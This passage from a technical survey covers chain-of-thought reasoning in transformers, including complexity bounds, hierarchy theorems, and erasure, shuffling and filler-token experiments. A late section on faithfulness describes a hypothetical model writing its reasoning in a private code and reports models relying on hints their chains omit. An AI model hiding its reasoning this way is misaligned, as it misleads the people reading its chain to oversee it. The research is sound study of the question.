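The Turing machine meets the time bound by storing on its tapes the vectors that attention compares and averages, one set for each token so far. There are n + t(n) tokens, and each attends to at most n + t(n) tokens. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 9,000, each attention head processes at most 100 million pairs. Each pair takes a few additions and multiplications of short numbers, which accounts for the powers of log n.

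The space bound relies on one forward pass being in TC⁰ and therefore in L. The Turing machine can compute the next token with very little memory, write it down, erase its working and begin on the next one. Only the chain accumulates, and it takes up t(n) cells.

The table gives the consequences for chains of different lengths, assuming log precision.

| Reasoning tokens | Known to be within reach | Known limit |
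|---|---|---|
| None | Majority, multiplication of n-bit numbers | TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | No known problem that needs the chain | TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a Turing machine does in linear time, including the word problem of A5 | Soft-quadratic time and linear memory |
| Proportional to n² | Finding out whether a directed graph has a path from one node to another | Time n⁴, apart from powers of log n, and memory n² |
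| Any polynomial in n | All of P | P |
| Unbounded, with a rule for stopping | Everything a Turing machine can compute | The same |

Merrill and Sabharwal's result is exact for polynomial chains because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial, which makes the lower and upper bounds both P. They add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. A quadratic chain for a 10,000-token prompt would have 100 million tokens, thousands of times as many as a reasoning model writes.

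A linear chain can do at least n steps of a Turing machine's work and at most about n². That may not be enough to check texts against every context-free grammar, which defines nested structures like those of most programming languages. The fastest known general method for this takes as long as multiplying two matrices, roughly n^2.37 steps. Linear chains can handle every context-free grammar only if there is a method that takes about n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

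Extra layers can replace some of a chain's steps. In the word problem of A5, four rounds of pairwise multiplication combine sixteen elements into one product. A network with enough layers for these rounds could write one running product for every sixteen elements, which would cut the chain to a sixteenth of its length, though the chain would still grow in proportion to n.

### Why logarithmic chains add so little

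In 2023 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that networks with chains of logarithmic length can solve only problems in L. Their result is a special case of their space bound, which treats the chain only as memory. The overview by Kolaitis and Sengupta gives the bound as TC⁰, which is tighter because L contains TC⁰. Li and colleagues obtain TC⁰ for networks with log precision.

The tighter bound follows from counting chains. With a vocabulary of two tokens, there are only n^c chains of c log₂ n tokens, so a circuit of polynomial size can contain a separate part for each one. Each part checks, at all positions in parallel, whether the network would write the chain's next token after the ones before it. A check is a single forward pass, so it needs only constant depth. Exactly one chain passes all its checks, and the circuit returns the answer that goes with it. This doesn't work for chains of n tokens,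 because there are 2^n of them.

The settings of the two theorems differ too. Kolaitis and Sengupta state the result for softmax attention. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length, while Merrill and Sabharwal use one network for all lengths. The counting argument works in all of these cases if one pass is in TC⁰ and the vocabulary does not grow with n. Li and colleagues also show that logarithmic chains stay inside the smaller class AC⁰ if the network has only a constant number of bits of precision.

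Merrill and Sabharwal had left open the possibility that chains of logarithmic length can solve the hardest problems in L. The tighter bound rules this out unless TC⁰ and L are equal. It also means that if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the chain length needed for the word problem of A5 grows faster than log n.

### A hierarchy of chain lengths

The table has wide gaps between its rows. Nothing in it shows, for example, that n^1.5 tokens can do more than n. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that they can. For every ε > 0,

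CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

where r(n) is any length of at least n that grows smoothly and is itself easy to compute. Some problem is therefore solvable with n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. Unlike the claim that A5 is out of reach for one pass, this theorem does not rest on an unproved conjecture.

The corresponding theorem for Turing machines dates from 1965. Its proof constructs a problem on which every machine below a certain speed fails, by running each machine on a suitable input and reversing its answer. This takes a universal machine, one that can run any other machine from a description. Le and colleagues found no clean way to define a transformer that runs other transformers, so they use the theorem about Turing machines instead. It implies that r⁹ steps can do more than r³. Together with Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds, this gives

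CoT(r) ⊆ TIME(r³) ⊊ TIME(r⁹) ⊆ CoT(r⁹)

The cube is a looser version of the soft-quadratic bound. The result is coarse, since it shows that n⁹ tokens give more computing power than n tokens but does not show the same for n² tokens.

A technique called padding refines this result. Suppose that n² tokens could solve no more problems than n tokens, so that CoT(n) = CoT(n²). Take any problem that some transformer solves with n³ tokens, and add m^1.5 asterisks to every input of length m. An input of 100 symbols gets 1,000 asterisks, which makes its length 1,100. The asterisks make the problem no harder, so a chain of 100³ = 1,000,000 tokens still solves it. This is less than 1,100² = 1,210,000, so the padded problem is in CoT(n²) and, by the assumption, also in CoT(n). Some transformer S therefore solves it with a number of tokens proportional to the padded length, which is 1,100 in this example.

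We can now build a transformer R that takes the original input of 100 symbols, writes the 1,000 asterisks itself as its first reasoning tokens, and then continues exactly as S would. The length of its whole chain is proportional to m^1.5, which is well within m². So every problem in CoT(n³) is in CoT(n²), and hence in CoT(n). Repeating the argument extends this to n⁵ and then to n⁹, which contradicts the coarse result, so the assumption must be false.

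Most of the proof is about making transformers do this. The one that solves the padded problem has to ignore the asterisks in its reasoning but also check that their number is correct, and R has to stop writing them at the right point. Le and colleagues assume saturated attention and log precision, as Merrill and Sabharwal do, and also let the position vectors contain the length of the input and the correct number of asterisks.

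Padding fails for chains shorter than the input because R has to write the padding as reasoning tokens. To separate √n tokens from n in the same way, R would again need m^1.5 asterisks but could write only about m tokens. For 100 symbols, it would need 1,000 asterisks and could write about 100, and the gap widens as m grows. Le and colleagues expect that a hierarchy also exists below n, but they leave the question open. Such a hierarchy cannot extend to the shortest chains on every machine. If a network's width may grow polynomially, one pass already computes everything in TC⁰, and by the counting argument log n tokens add nothing.

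### Problems that need a long chain

The hierarchy theorem guarantees that a suitable problem exists at each level, but it doesn't identify a familiar one. In principle, the theory of algorithms could provide lower bounds for familiar problems. A forward pass takes about n² operations, so a short chain amounts to a fast algorithm, and a problem with no fast algorithm must need a long chain. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, point out that this rarely helps. For problems like searching a graph, complexity theory has almost no proven lower bounds beyond linear time, and dividing a linear bound by n² operations per token gives a minimum chain length of less than one token.

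The bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO) is a model that limits the flow of information inside the network. If the text is split at any point into a beginning and an end, the end can receive information about the beginning in only two ways. The first is a summary of *a* bits, which must be the same whatever the end contains, because earlier positions in a transformer cannot attend to later ones. The second is attention, which can fetch *b* individual tokens from the beginning. The model can do any amount of computation on either side of the split, but it must produce the right token wherever the split falls. These limits apply to each reasoning token in turn.

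Tomlinson and colleagues prove that if a and b stay constant as the input grows, three problems need chains at least proportional to the input:

- Majority, which asks whether a string of n bits has more 1s than 0s, needs Ω(n) tokens, meaning at least some fixed fraction of n.
- Triplet matching asks whether any two earlier numbers in a list of n add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number. It also needs Ω(n).
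- Reachability, which asks whether a directed graph with m edges has a path between two given nodes, needs Ω(m).

The proof for majority shows where the length comes from. Suppose the summary is a single bit, and three beginnings differ only in three positions, which contain three, two and one 1s respectively. Two of the beginnings must share a summary, say those with three and two. If the end is 0, 0, 1 and the rest of the text has equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the other six symbols include four 1s with the first beginning, which is a majority, but only three with the second, which is not.

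The machine can distinguish these inputs only if attention retrieves one of the three critical positions. To prevent this, the proof places symbols common to both inputs at the positions attention would select first. Each further reasoning token can direct attention to new positions, so it requires more of these shared symbols, but only a fixed number. When the chain is much shorter than the input, they all fit. The machine then receives the same information at every step for both inputs, so it writes the same chain and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of them.

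This is consistent with the TC⁰ results, even though a single majority gate solves majority, because the two results assume different machines. A transformer with log precision needs no reasoning tokens for majority, because one attention head can average all the bits and the feed-forward part can check whether the average is above one half. An average of n bits has n + 1 possible values, so storing it takes about log n bits, which fit within log precision but not in a summary of constant size.

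The ordering is reversed for the word problem of A5, which takes no reasoning tokens on the BAPO machine. The summary can be the product of all the elements before the cut, and the machine multiplies it by the elements after the cut. Six bits are enough for the summary because there are only 60 possible products. BAPO counts communication and ignores serial depth, while the TC⁰ bound restricts depth and allows counts to be transferred. The ordering changes again on a third machine, where each attention head can fetch only one token. Tomlinson and colleagues report that Bavandpour and colleagues proved in 2025 that parity, whether the number of 1s is odd or even, needs a chain of linear length on this machine. On the BAPO machine, parity needs a one-bit summary and no chain. A lower bound on chain length therefore depends on both the problem and the machine.

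If both sides of the cut can do unlimited computation, n + 1 tokens are enough for any decision problem, even one that no Turing machine can solve. The machine copies out its input, so every cut leaves one side with a complete copy, and that side can compute anything. To get meaningful upper bounds, Tomlinson and colleagues require that a machine with the same limits can also produce the summary. Triplet matching then takes a number of tokens proportional to n, which matches the lower bound. Majority takes at most about n log n tokens, because the chain has to write out a running count digit by digit. Reachability in a graph with n nodes takes at most about n².

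Some problems that this machine can't solve in one step can be solved with a short chain. Pointer chasing is like the earlier example of a problem in L, except that the task is to follow a given number of references through a list. The chain needs one token per reference, so following √n references in a list of n entries takes √n tokens.

Tomlinson and colleagues also measured how many tokens two commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, used on the three problems. Newer models have since replaced both. The inputs ranged in size from 5 to 101, with 500 examples at each size. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2's accuracy soon fell to the level of guessing. With reasoning on, its accuracy was nearly perfect at every effort setting, and the number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on majority and triplet matching at size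 101, or 80 to 90 per input symbol, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75% on the larger inputs.

Linear growth is weak evidence for the bound, since a model may go through its input item by item even when the task doesn't require it. Limiting the length of the reasoning is a better test. Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its visible answer, in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplet matching and reachability, 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the accuracy lost by turning off internal reasoning, but 200 words were nearly enough for perfect scores at size 101. Fixed limits fail as inputs grow, as the theory predicts, although the internal chains were much longer than they had to be.

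The results for majority are less clear. In its visible answers, GPT-5.2 often refused to count one symbol at a time or gave a wrong total without counting. A count up to 101 fits into seven bits, so hardware precision does not explain why the model fails without reasoning. The machine may have a smaller effective bandwidth than its number format suggests, or training may have failed to find a program that the machine could run. These experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

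### What Turing completeness requires

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic's *Attention Is Turing Complete* (2021) gave an influential proof that transformers are Turing-complete. As Merrill and Sabharwal describe it, the construction uses the older encoder–decoder design, a non-standard form of attention and no layer normalisation. It also puts the numbers i, 1/i and 1/i² into the vector for position i. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction does not use i, which layer normalisation rules out, but their proof covers only running times that are at most polynomial.

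Any such proof must allow the chain to grow as long as the computation. In these constructions the context must grow too, because the transformer reconstructs the tape from its record of earlier writes. If an old token drops out of the context, the machine may lose a symbol it needs later.

The chain also needs a rule for stopping. The definition of CoT(t(n)) fixes the number of tokens in advance, but we can't do this for Turing machines in general. If we could compute a limit on the running time of every program that eventually halts, we could decide whether a program halts by running it up to the limit. No method decides this for all programs. Kolaitis and Sengupta therefore note that a Turing-complete transformer must end its own chain by producing a special token, which it never does on some inputs.

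As the chain gets longer, the network has to tell more positions apart, so something else has to grow too. In most proofs, the precision grows. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) lets the number of layers and the width grow instead. The next table draws on that paper's comparison. In the table, t is the number of steps the Turing machine takes, s is the amount of memory it uses, and each entry shows how a quantity grows.

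| Construction | Bits of precision | Layers | Tokens written | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | log t | Constant | t | t |
| Jiang and colleagues | t | Constant | Exponential in t | Exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, ordinary chain | log log t | log t | t | t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summarised chain | log log s | log s | t | s |

Jiang and colleagues' construction is the only one in the table that uses ordinary softmax attention and a single network for computations of every length, but its chain becomes exponentially long. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the same result under log precision, which is consistent because the logarithm of an exponentially long context is proportional to t.

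The layer-norm hash has narrow margins, so softmax attention would blend neighbouring positions unless the weights became enormous. Brösamle and Eckstein's networks instead store each position as a string of binary digits, one per coordinate, and keep nearly all internal values at −1, 0 or 1. This keeps the attention scores well apart, so the construction tolerates rounding. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. Rounding can break the earlier log-precision constructions at small context lengths, even with 32 bits.

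The size of the network has to be chosen for a maximum running time, so no single network of this kind is Turing-complete, but the family as a whole can run any program. The number of layers grows roughly with the logarithm of the running time, so going from a million steps to a million million roughly doubles it.

### Summarised chains

An ordinary chain keeps every token, including those that no longer matter. In a summarised chain, the model writes a segment of reasoning and ends it with a summary. The software around the model then deletes everything else, and the model continues from the summary. Several groups had proposed versions of this before Brösamle and Eckstein analysed it.

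For the model to imitate a Turing machine, the summary needs to contain the machine's state, tape contents and head positions. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that the total number of tokens still grows with the running time, but the context has to grow only with the machine's memory. For example, suppose a program looks for a setting of 40 switches that satisfies a list of conditions by trying all of the roughly 10^12 settings in turn. An ordinary chain would need more than 10^12 tokens in its context. With summaries, the context only has to hold the conditions, the current setting and some working.

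If the number of segments is unlimited, a context of polynomial size is enough to solve any problem that a Turing machine can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. This class of problems contains P, and most specialists believe it is larger than P.

Brösamle and Eckstein also trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku, which tries digits and backtracks when it gets stuck. Small models reliably solved very hard puzzles when they used summaries to keep the context short, but models of the same size with ordinary chains of thought failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models performed better with long contexts, as the new construction suggests, while increasing precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This evidence comes from one task, in which the models had a complete procedure to copy.

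### Models with a fixed context window

Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a real model has a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens. Strictly speaking, no complexity class then separates the one-pass machine M_0 from the extended machine M_T, because only finitely many prompts fit into the window and a shallow circuit of astronomical size could store the answer to each.

Reasoning tokens still allow far more serial computation than a single pass. If a prompt takes up 6,000 tokens of such a window, there is room for 250,000 reasoning tokens. A network with 100 layers can then apply up to 25 million layers one after another, compared with 100 in a single pass.

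Without summaries, the run ends when the window is full, so the model is not Turing-complete. With summaries, it can continue, but the window can hold only finitely many texts. If the model always picks the most probable token, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier text and repeat itself from there. The same is true of any physical computer, because its memory is also finite. With summaries, the window limits the model's memory, and the token budget T limits how long it can compute.

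## Do trained models do their serial work in the chain of thought?

A model with room for 250,000 reasoning tokens might not use them for computation. The forward pass that reads the question could already determine the answer, in which case the chain would have no effect on it. Researchers test this by letting a trained model write its chain and then altering the text before the model answers. A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well any model could do with no chain. *Ceiling of a Task*, by He, Fan and colleagues, provides that comparison for some tasks.

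### The ceiling of a task

The ceiling is the best accuracy that any constant-depth circuit can reach on a task. In symbols,

shallow_n(d, s) = max Pr[ C(x, r) = y(x) ]

where the maximum runs over all circuits C that use the gates of TC⁰ and have depth at most d and size at most n^s. Here x is a random input of length n, y(x) is its correct answer, and r is a string of random bits that the circuit may use. Both d and s have to stay fixed as n grows. At any single length, a large enough circuit could store every answer, and the ceiling would always be 1.

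Earlier theorems about the word problem of A5, the task of multiplying a list of rearrangements of five objects, imply only that a shallow circuit fails on some inputs. A model could obey them and still score 99.9% without a chain. He, Fan and colleagues therefore distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits answers every input correctly.
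- It is average-case serial if the ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed amount once inputs are long enough.
- It is maximally serial if the ceiling sinks to the accuracy of blind guessing, apart from a term that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n.

Word problems provide examples of each, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

| Group | Inputs | Ceiling for long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z60, addition on a clock with 60 hours | Any | 1 | Not serial |
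| A4 × Z5, a solvable group with 60 elements | Any | 1 | Not serial |
| A5 | Nearly always at most three elements that move anything | Approaches 1 | Inherently serial |
| S5, all 120 rearrangements of five objects | Uniformly random | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A5 | Uniformly random | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

In S5, a shallow circuit can count the odd elements in the list, which are those that amount to an odd number of swaps. The count determines whether the product is odd or even, which narrows it from 120 candidates to 60. A5 contains only even rearrangements, so this shortcut doesn't narrow down the product, and a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola implies that no other shortcut does either.

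The proof turns a slight advantage on random lists into a correct answer on every list. Suppose a shallow circuit multiplies random lists in A5 correctly a little more often than 1 time in 60. Given any particular list, draw random elements h_0, …, h_n and replace each g_i by

h_(i−1)⁻¹ g_i h_i

The new list is uniformly random, and its product is h_0⁻¹ · y(x) · h_n, because the elements in between cancel. The circuit's guess for the new list therefore gives a guess for the old one. With polynomially many guesses, all made in parallel, even a small advantage can be detected from how often each candidate comes up. A constant-depth circuit could then solve the word problem on every list, which contradicts the assumption. The proof assumes that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length, which is slightly stronger than the usual conjecture.

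### Necessity, depth and locality

A procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times, say five, is still a shallow circuit, because five stacks of constant depth have constant depth together. It therefore can't compute anything beyond the limit for shallow circuits. He, Fan and colleagues use this to derive three theorems that hold for any log-precision transformer, regardless of its training.

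The necessity theorem covers experiments that erase the chain by replacing it with text that does not depend on it, such as dots, random tokens or repetitions of the question. The model has run T passes to write its chain, but the answer now depends only on the question, the replacement text and one last pass, which together form a shallow circuit. Accuracy after erasing therefore cannot exceed the ceiling.

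The depth theorem concerns how the chain came about. Suppose a shallow circuit could write chains similar to the model's own. Let η be the average distance between the two, measured as the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of chains. Putting the circuit's chains in place of the model's changes accuracy by at most η, and by the necessity theorem the result cannot exceed the ceiling. Hence

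accuracy − ceiling ≤ η

If a model scores 0.9 on long random lists of elements of A5, η is at least about 0.88. No fixed number of parallel rounds can draft the model's chain of thought, even roughly, so its tokens have to build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

Locality is the same reasoning applied to the final answer, which the model produces in one pass, or a few if the answer is several tokens long. A shallow circuit must therefore be able to compute the answer from the question and the finished chain. The last pass can add a fixed number of serial steps, but any serial work that grows with the input must be finished by the end of the chain.

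The same bound holds if someone cuts or shuffles the chain, since accuracy cannot exceed what the best shallow reader could get from the remaining text. If accuracy survives a shuffle, the shuffled text must still contain the answer in readable form. A drop in accuracy is much less informative. He, Fan and colleagues construct two transformers that write identical chains, consisting of n running products followed by 2n + 1 copies of the last one. One answers with the most frequent token, so it remains perfect after a shuffle. The other outputs a fixed symbol if the chain doesn't have its usual form, so it falls to chance. A drop is evidence about the chain's content only when text is erased, and even then the only unavoidable loss is the accuracy above the bound.

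### Small transformers with known ceilings

To compare trained models with these ceilings, He, Fan and colleagues trained transformers with two, four or eight layers from scratch on word problems, mostly with lists of 8 to 128 elements. One set of models learned to write the running products before answering. Another set had to answer in one pass but was given the correct running product at every position as a training target, so a lack of guidance could not explain its failures.

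On A5, the models with a chain were perfect at every length. Erasing the chain reduced their accuracy to between 0.0148 and 0.0188, around the chance level of 0.0167. Models without a chain did well only on short lists. Their accuracy collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while eight layers still reached 0.886 at 64. The number of elements that a single pass could track levelled off at about 8, 30 and 110 for two, four and eight layers. We would expect this pattern if serial depth is the bottleneck.

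A drop in accuracy after erasing the chain shows that a particular trained model relies on it, but not that the task requires one. On the control groups, Z60 and A4 × Z5, models that had learned to use a chain also fell to chance without it, although the ceiling there is 1. On Z60, models trained to answer in one pass got every product right at 128 elements.

Models still relied on their chains of thought after reinforcement learning. The researchers first taught four-layer models to write running products for lists of 32 elements. They stopped before accuracy was high, because a model that always succeeds gets the same reward every time and can't learn from it. They then rewarded only correct final answers, using three common algorithms. The models reached accuracies of 0.709 to 0.804 with their chains and 0.014 to 0.019 without them. Because the models had copied the form of the chain from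 worked examples, the experiment shows that an outcome reward can preserve serial work in the chain, but not that it would create that work.

In another experiment, four-layer models were trained to write only every second, fourth or eighth product, and so on. They performed at chance with every shortened chain, even when it had half the usual number of steps. The theorems don't predict this, because a chain of n/2 steps still grows with the input. A lack of layers doesn't explain this well either, since other four-layer models could track about 30 elements in a single pass. Training probably failed to find weights that would have worked.

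### Erasing and shuffling the chains of open models

He, Fan and colleagues ran similar experiments on four reasoning models with public weights: Qwen3-32B and three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They tested all four on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and Qwen3-32B also on the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. After each model wrote its chain as usual, the researchers changed the text, closed the reasoning block and made the model complete a line beginning "Final Answer".

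Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the four models' accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.52 to 0.60. The remaining accuracy was between 0.13 and 0.33, and was highest for the largest model. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82 on AIME 2024 and by 0.69 on AIME 2025. Random tokens, repetitions of the question and an empty chain gave results within 0.11 of filler.

Qwen3 models given further reinforcement learning showed the same pattern, whether or not the reward was meaningful. A 14-billion-parameter model rewarded for correct answers scored 0.874 with its own chain and 0.316 when filler replaced it. An 8-billion-parameter model whose reward was a random bit fell from 0.695 to 0.280.

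When Qwen3-32B had to answer AIME 2024 problems from only the beginning of its chain of thought, its accuracy closely followed how often that part already contained the correct answer.

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Kept part contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.133 | 0.158 |
| First half | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| First three quarters | 0.600 | 0.683 |

The model therefore doesn't usually state its answer first and then use the rest of the chain to justify it. The match is imperfect evidence of this, because a number can appear in the working before the steps that establish it as the answer.

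Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain changed accuracy by at most 0.045 on any model or benchmark. Shuffling the individual tokens did about as much damage as removing the chain, with accuracy falling to zero on AIME and to 0.333 on MATH-500. The order of the reasoning can still matter while the model writes the chain, because each new token depends on those before it. The sentences were shuffled only after the model had written them in their original order. By then, the model only had to find the sentence that gave the answer, and shuffling sentences leaves that sentence intact.

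The token shuffle is harder to interpret. The correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains, yet the models did not use it. He, Fan and colleagues suggest that recovering the answer would require serial work to put the tokens back in order. But their pair of transformers with identical chains shows that a drop after shuffling may reflect only how the last pass processes unfamiliar text.

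### What the drops leave open

Nobody knows the ceilings of AIME and MATH-500. Without their chains, these models scored 0.13 to 0.33 on MATH-500 under this protocol, and a better one-pass program might score higher. The necessity theorem gives only an upper bound on accuracy after erasing, so a large drop is compatible with any ceiling, including 1.

Erasing also leaves the model with thousands of meaningless tokens where its reasoning should be, a situation it rarely or never encountered in training, and this may account for some of the lost accuracy. Another problem is that the forced answer may not depend on the chain at all. He, Fan and colleagues excluded three of their 22 reinforcement-learning checkpoints for this reason, including one that scored 0.325 whether its chain was complete, shuffled or missing.

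Qwen3 models work through both serial and non-serial tasks step by step, so their dependence on the chain doesn't show which tasks require it. The strongest evidence comes from word problems posed in ordinary language as rotations of an object with 60 named orientations. With lists of only four rotations, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 on A5 with its chain and 0.01 with filler. On Z60 the scores were 0.60 and 0.01. The researchers had expected almost no drop on Z60 because it has a one-pass solution at every length. On a task of counting marked items in a text, filler reduced Qwen3-32B's score from 0.97 to 0.17 at the longest setting.

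Four multiplications are also far too few for an asymptotic theorem to forbid. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, illustrates the gap with a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu from 2024, which needs no unproved conjecture. It says that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads per layer, d the size of each head's vectors, p the number of bits of precision and n the prompt length. For a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters, the left side is 57,344, and the theorem begins to apply at prompts of around 10^(10^34) tokens.

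Depth might still limit real models long before any theorem applies. Kurtulush tested this by comparing models' direct answers with their answers after a chain of thought. The three models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion, all older models without a built-in reasoning phase. On most benchmarks, Kurtulush limited direct answers to 32 or 64 tokens, which left little room for intermediate steps.

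Chains of thought raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. They added between 0 and 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC, which mostly test knowledge. Kurtulush had predicted that chains would lower scores there and reports that the prediction was false. The only clear drop was on the programming benchmark HumanEval, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost 28.7 points while the 32-billion one gained 23.2. The loss remains unexplained. Direct answers on HumanEval could run to 256 tokens, so the comparison was between writing code immediately and explaining it first.

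The most relevant result is that, within a benchmark, a chain helped more on deeper problems. Kurtulush estimated the depth of each MATH problem by counting equations. From the shallowest to the deepest group, the 32-billion-parameter model's direct accuracy fell from 45.5% to 15.4%, but its accuracy with a chain fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. If the deeper problems were harder in every way, we would expect accuracy with a chain to fall much more. On GSM8K, the deepest group has only 14 problems, of which the model solved one directly and 13 with a chain. New versions of the GSM8K problems with different names and numbers gave similar gains, so memorised answers cannot explain the pattern.

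This supports the idea that longer calculations depend more on the chain, and the experiment avoids the disruption that erasing causes. The evidence is still indirect because the depth estimates are rough and a longer answer provides both more computation and a place to store results. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate these two effects.

### Filler tokens

Filler tokens can separate the effect of extra positions from the effect of written results, because they give the network more positions to compute on but no written results. Suppose a row of dots stands between the question and the answer. Since every dot is known in advance, the whole text can go through the network at once, like a longer prompt. The hidden vectors at a dot can hold useful results, but later positions can read them only at a higher layer, so the computation ends after the network's L layers however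 many dots there are. A reasoning token, by contrast, carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom.

So filler tokens add parallel width but no serial depth. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens stays inside TC⁰, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. The extra width can still matter a great deal within TC⁰.

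The main example is 3SUM. Given a list of short strings of digits, the task is to decide whether any three add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 are both 10. With about n² dots for a list of n strings, the model can add one pair at each dot. The next layer looks for a third string that completes the sum, and the last position checks whether any dot found one. The whole computation needs only a few steps in sequence.

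Pfau and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with 34 million parameters on this task. At a length of 12 strings, the model with filler scored 100%. The model without filler scored 66%, which they describe as close to random, even though it trained for five times as many steps. This shows that extra tokens can help even when they are meaningless.

But models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those that saw only filler during training remained at about 71% on a slightly longer version. Models succeeded when half of the training examples wrote out all the pair sums in a fixed order, which taught them a method they could also run in parallel. Training on chains whose later steps depended on earlier results did not help in eight of nine runs. Ordinary reasoning usually has this dependence, so in 2024 it seemed unlikely that large models would learn to use filler by themselves.

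Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models, benefit from filler such as dots without special training for it. On small systems of equations, where each value depends on the previous one, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. On a simpler task, dots, numbers and letters worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences did worse. On sums of two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points.

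They also decoded intermediate values from the hidden vectors. With filler, these values appeared at successive layers in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over the dots. With a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Copying the hidden states at the dots from one problem into another changed the model's answer about 35% of the time, so the model was using the information in them. The comparison with a written chain covers one task and relies on averaged pictures, but it fits the theory that the dots widen a single pass.

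These equations take about four dependent steps. Trained models can therefore do short serial calculations in their layers, sometimes with help from meaningless filler tokens. The theorems concern only calculations that need more serial steps than the layers can perform. In the experiments on MATH-500 and AIME, filler did not do much better than an empty chain, which suggests that extra width alone could not replace what the models had written.

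### Carrying a computation and describing it

A chain can carry a computation without describing it truthfully. Suppose a model writes each running product in A5 in a private code that gives every element another element's name, then decodes the last product to answer. The written products would be wrong if read literally, but the answer would be right, and erasing the chain would reduce accuracy to chance, 1/60. A chain can also show correct working without carrying the computation, if the model's hidden layers had already fixed the answer.

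Researchers call a chain faithful if it gives a true account of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) lists causal relevance among the requirements, and counts a statement in the chain as causally irrelevant if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. A coded chain would pass this kind of test, since changing its tokens changes the answer, but it would still mislead a reader who reads its words literally.

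Researchers can test faithfulness by putting a hint about the answer in the question and checking whether the chain mentions the hint. Brauer and colleagues summarise a 2025 study of this kind by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which reasoning models often relied on hints that their chains did not mention. Disclosure rates were often below 20%, though much higher in some settings. These results are compatible with large losses when the chain is erased, because copying a hinted answer takes only a simple lookup, which a model can do in one pass. Neither the necessity theorem nor the depth theorem therefore requires any sign of the hint in the chain.

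According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of work on how models report their own reasoning, answers depend more on the chain of thought when a problem needs more computation and when a model has been trained specifically to reason. Larger models without such training tend to reach their answers without relying on the chain.

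## Where does the machine end?

A chain of thought can do serial work that the network's layers cannot. So can a Python interpreter or a file of notes, and if the reasoning tokens are part of the machine, perhaps these are too. The boundary matters because bounded optimality ranks programs only once the architecture M that runs them is fixed.

### Three candidate boundaries

The table shows what fills each slot in Russell and Subramanian's definition when the machine ends after one pass, when it includes the decoding loop, and when it also includes tools.

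| Slot | One pass (M_0) | Loop with a budget of T tokens (M_T) | Loop plus tools or outside memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Weights | Weights | Weights |
| Internal state | None | The prompt and all tokens since | The same, plus whatever the tools store |
| Percept | Prompt | Prompt at the first step, then nothing | Prompt, then any news about the world that tools return |
| Action | Answer | Null until the answer | Null until the answer, or until a call that changes the world |

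On M_T, one time step is one forward pass. The prompt arrives as a percept at the first step, but later passes need it too, so the machine must keep it in the internal state along with the tokens written since. While the model reasons, its action is null, and the answer is the first real action. Russell and Subramanian mostly study tasks made up of separate episodes. Each episode ends with an action, and their architecture then resets the internal state to its starting value. A chat system that discards the reasoning tokens after each answer resets its chain of thought in the same way.

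The third boundary leaves open whether the interpreter is part of the machine. If it is outside, a line of code is an action and the printed result is a percept. If it is inside, both are steps in the machine's computation.

### What one step passes to the next

The internal state of M_T is the token string. The cache of vectors from earlier positions doesn't add to it, because attention only reaches backwards and the network can recompute the same vectors from the text.

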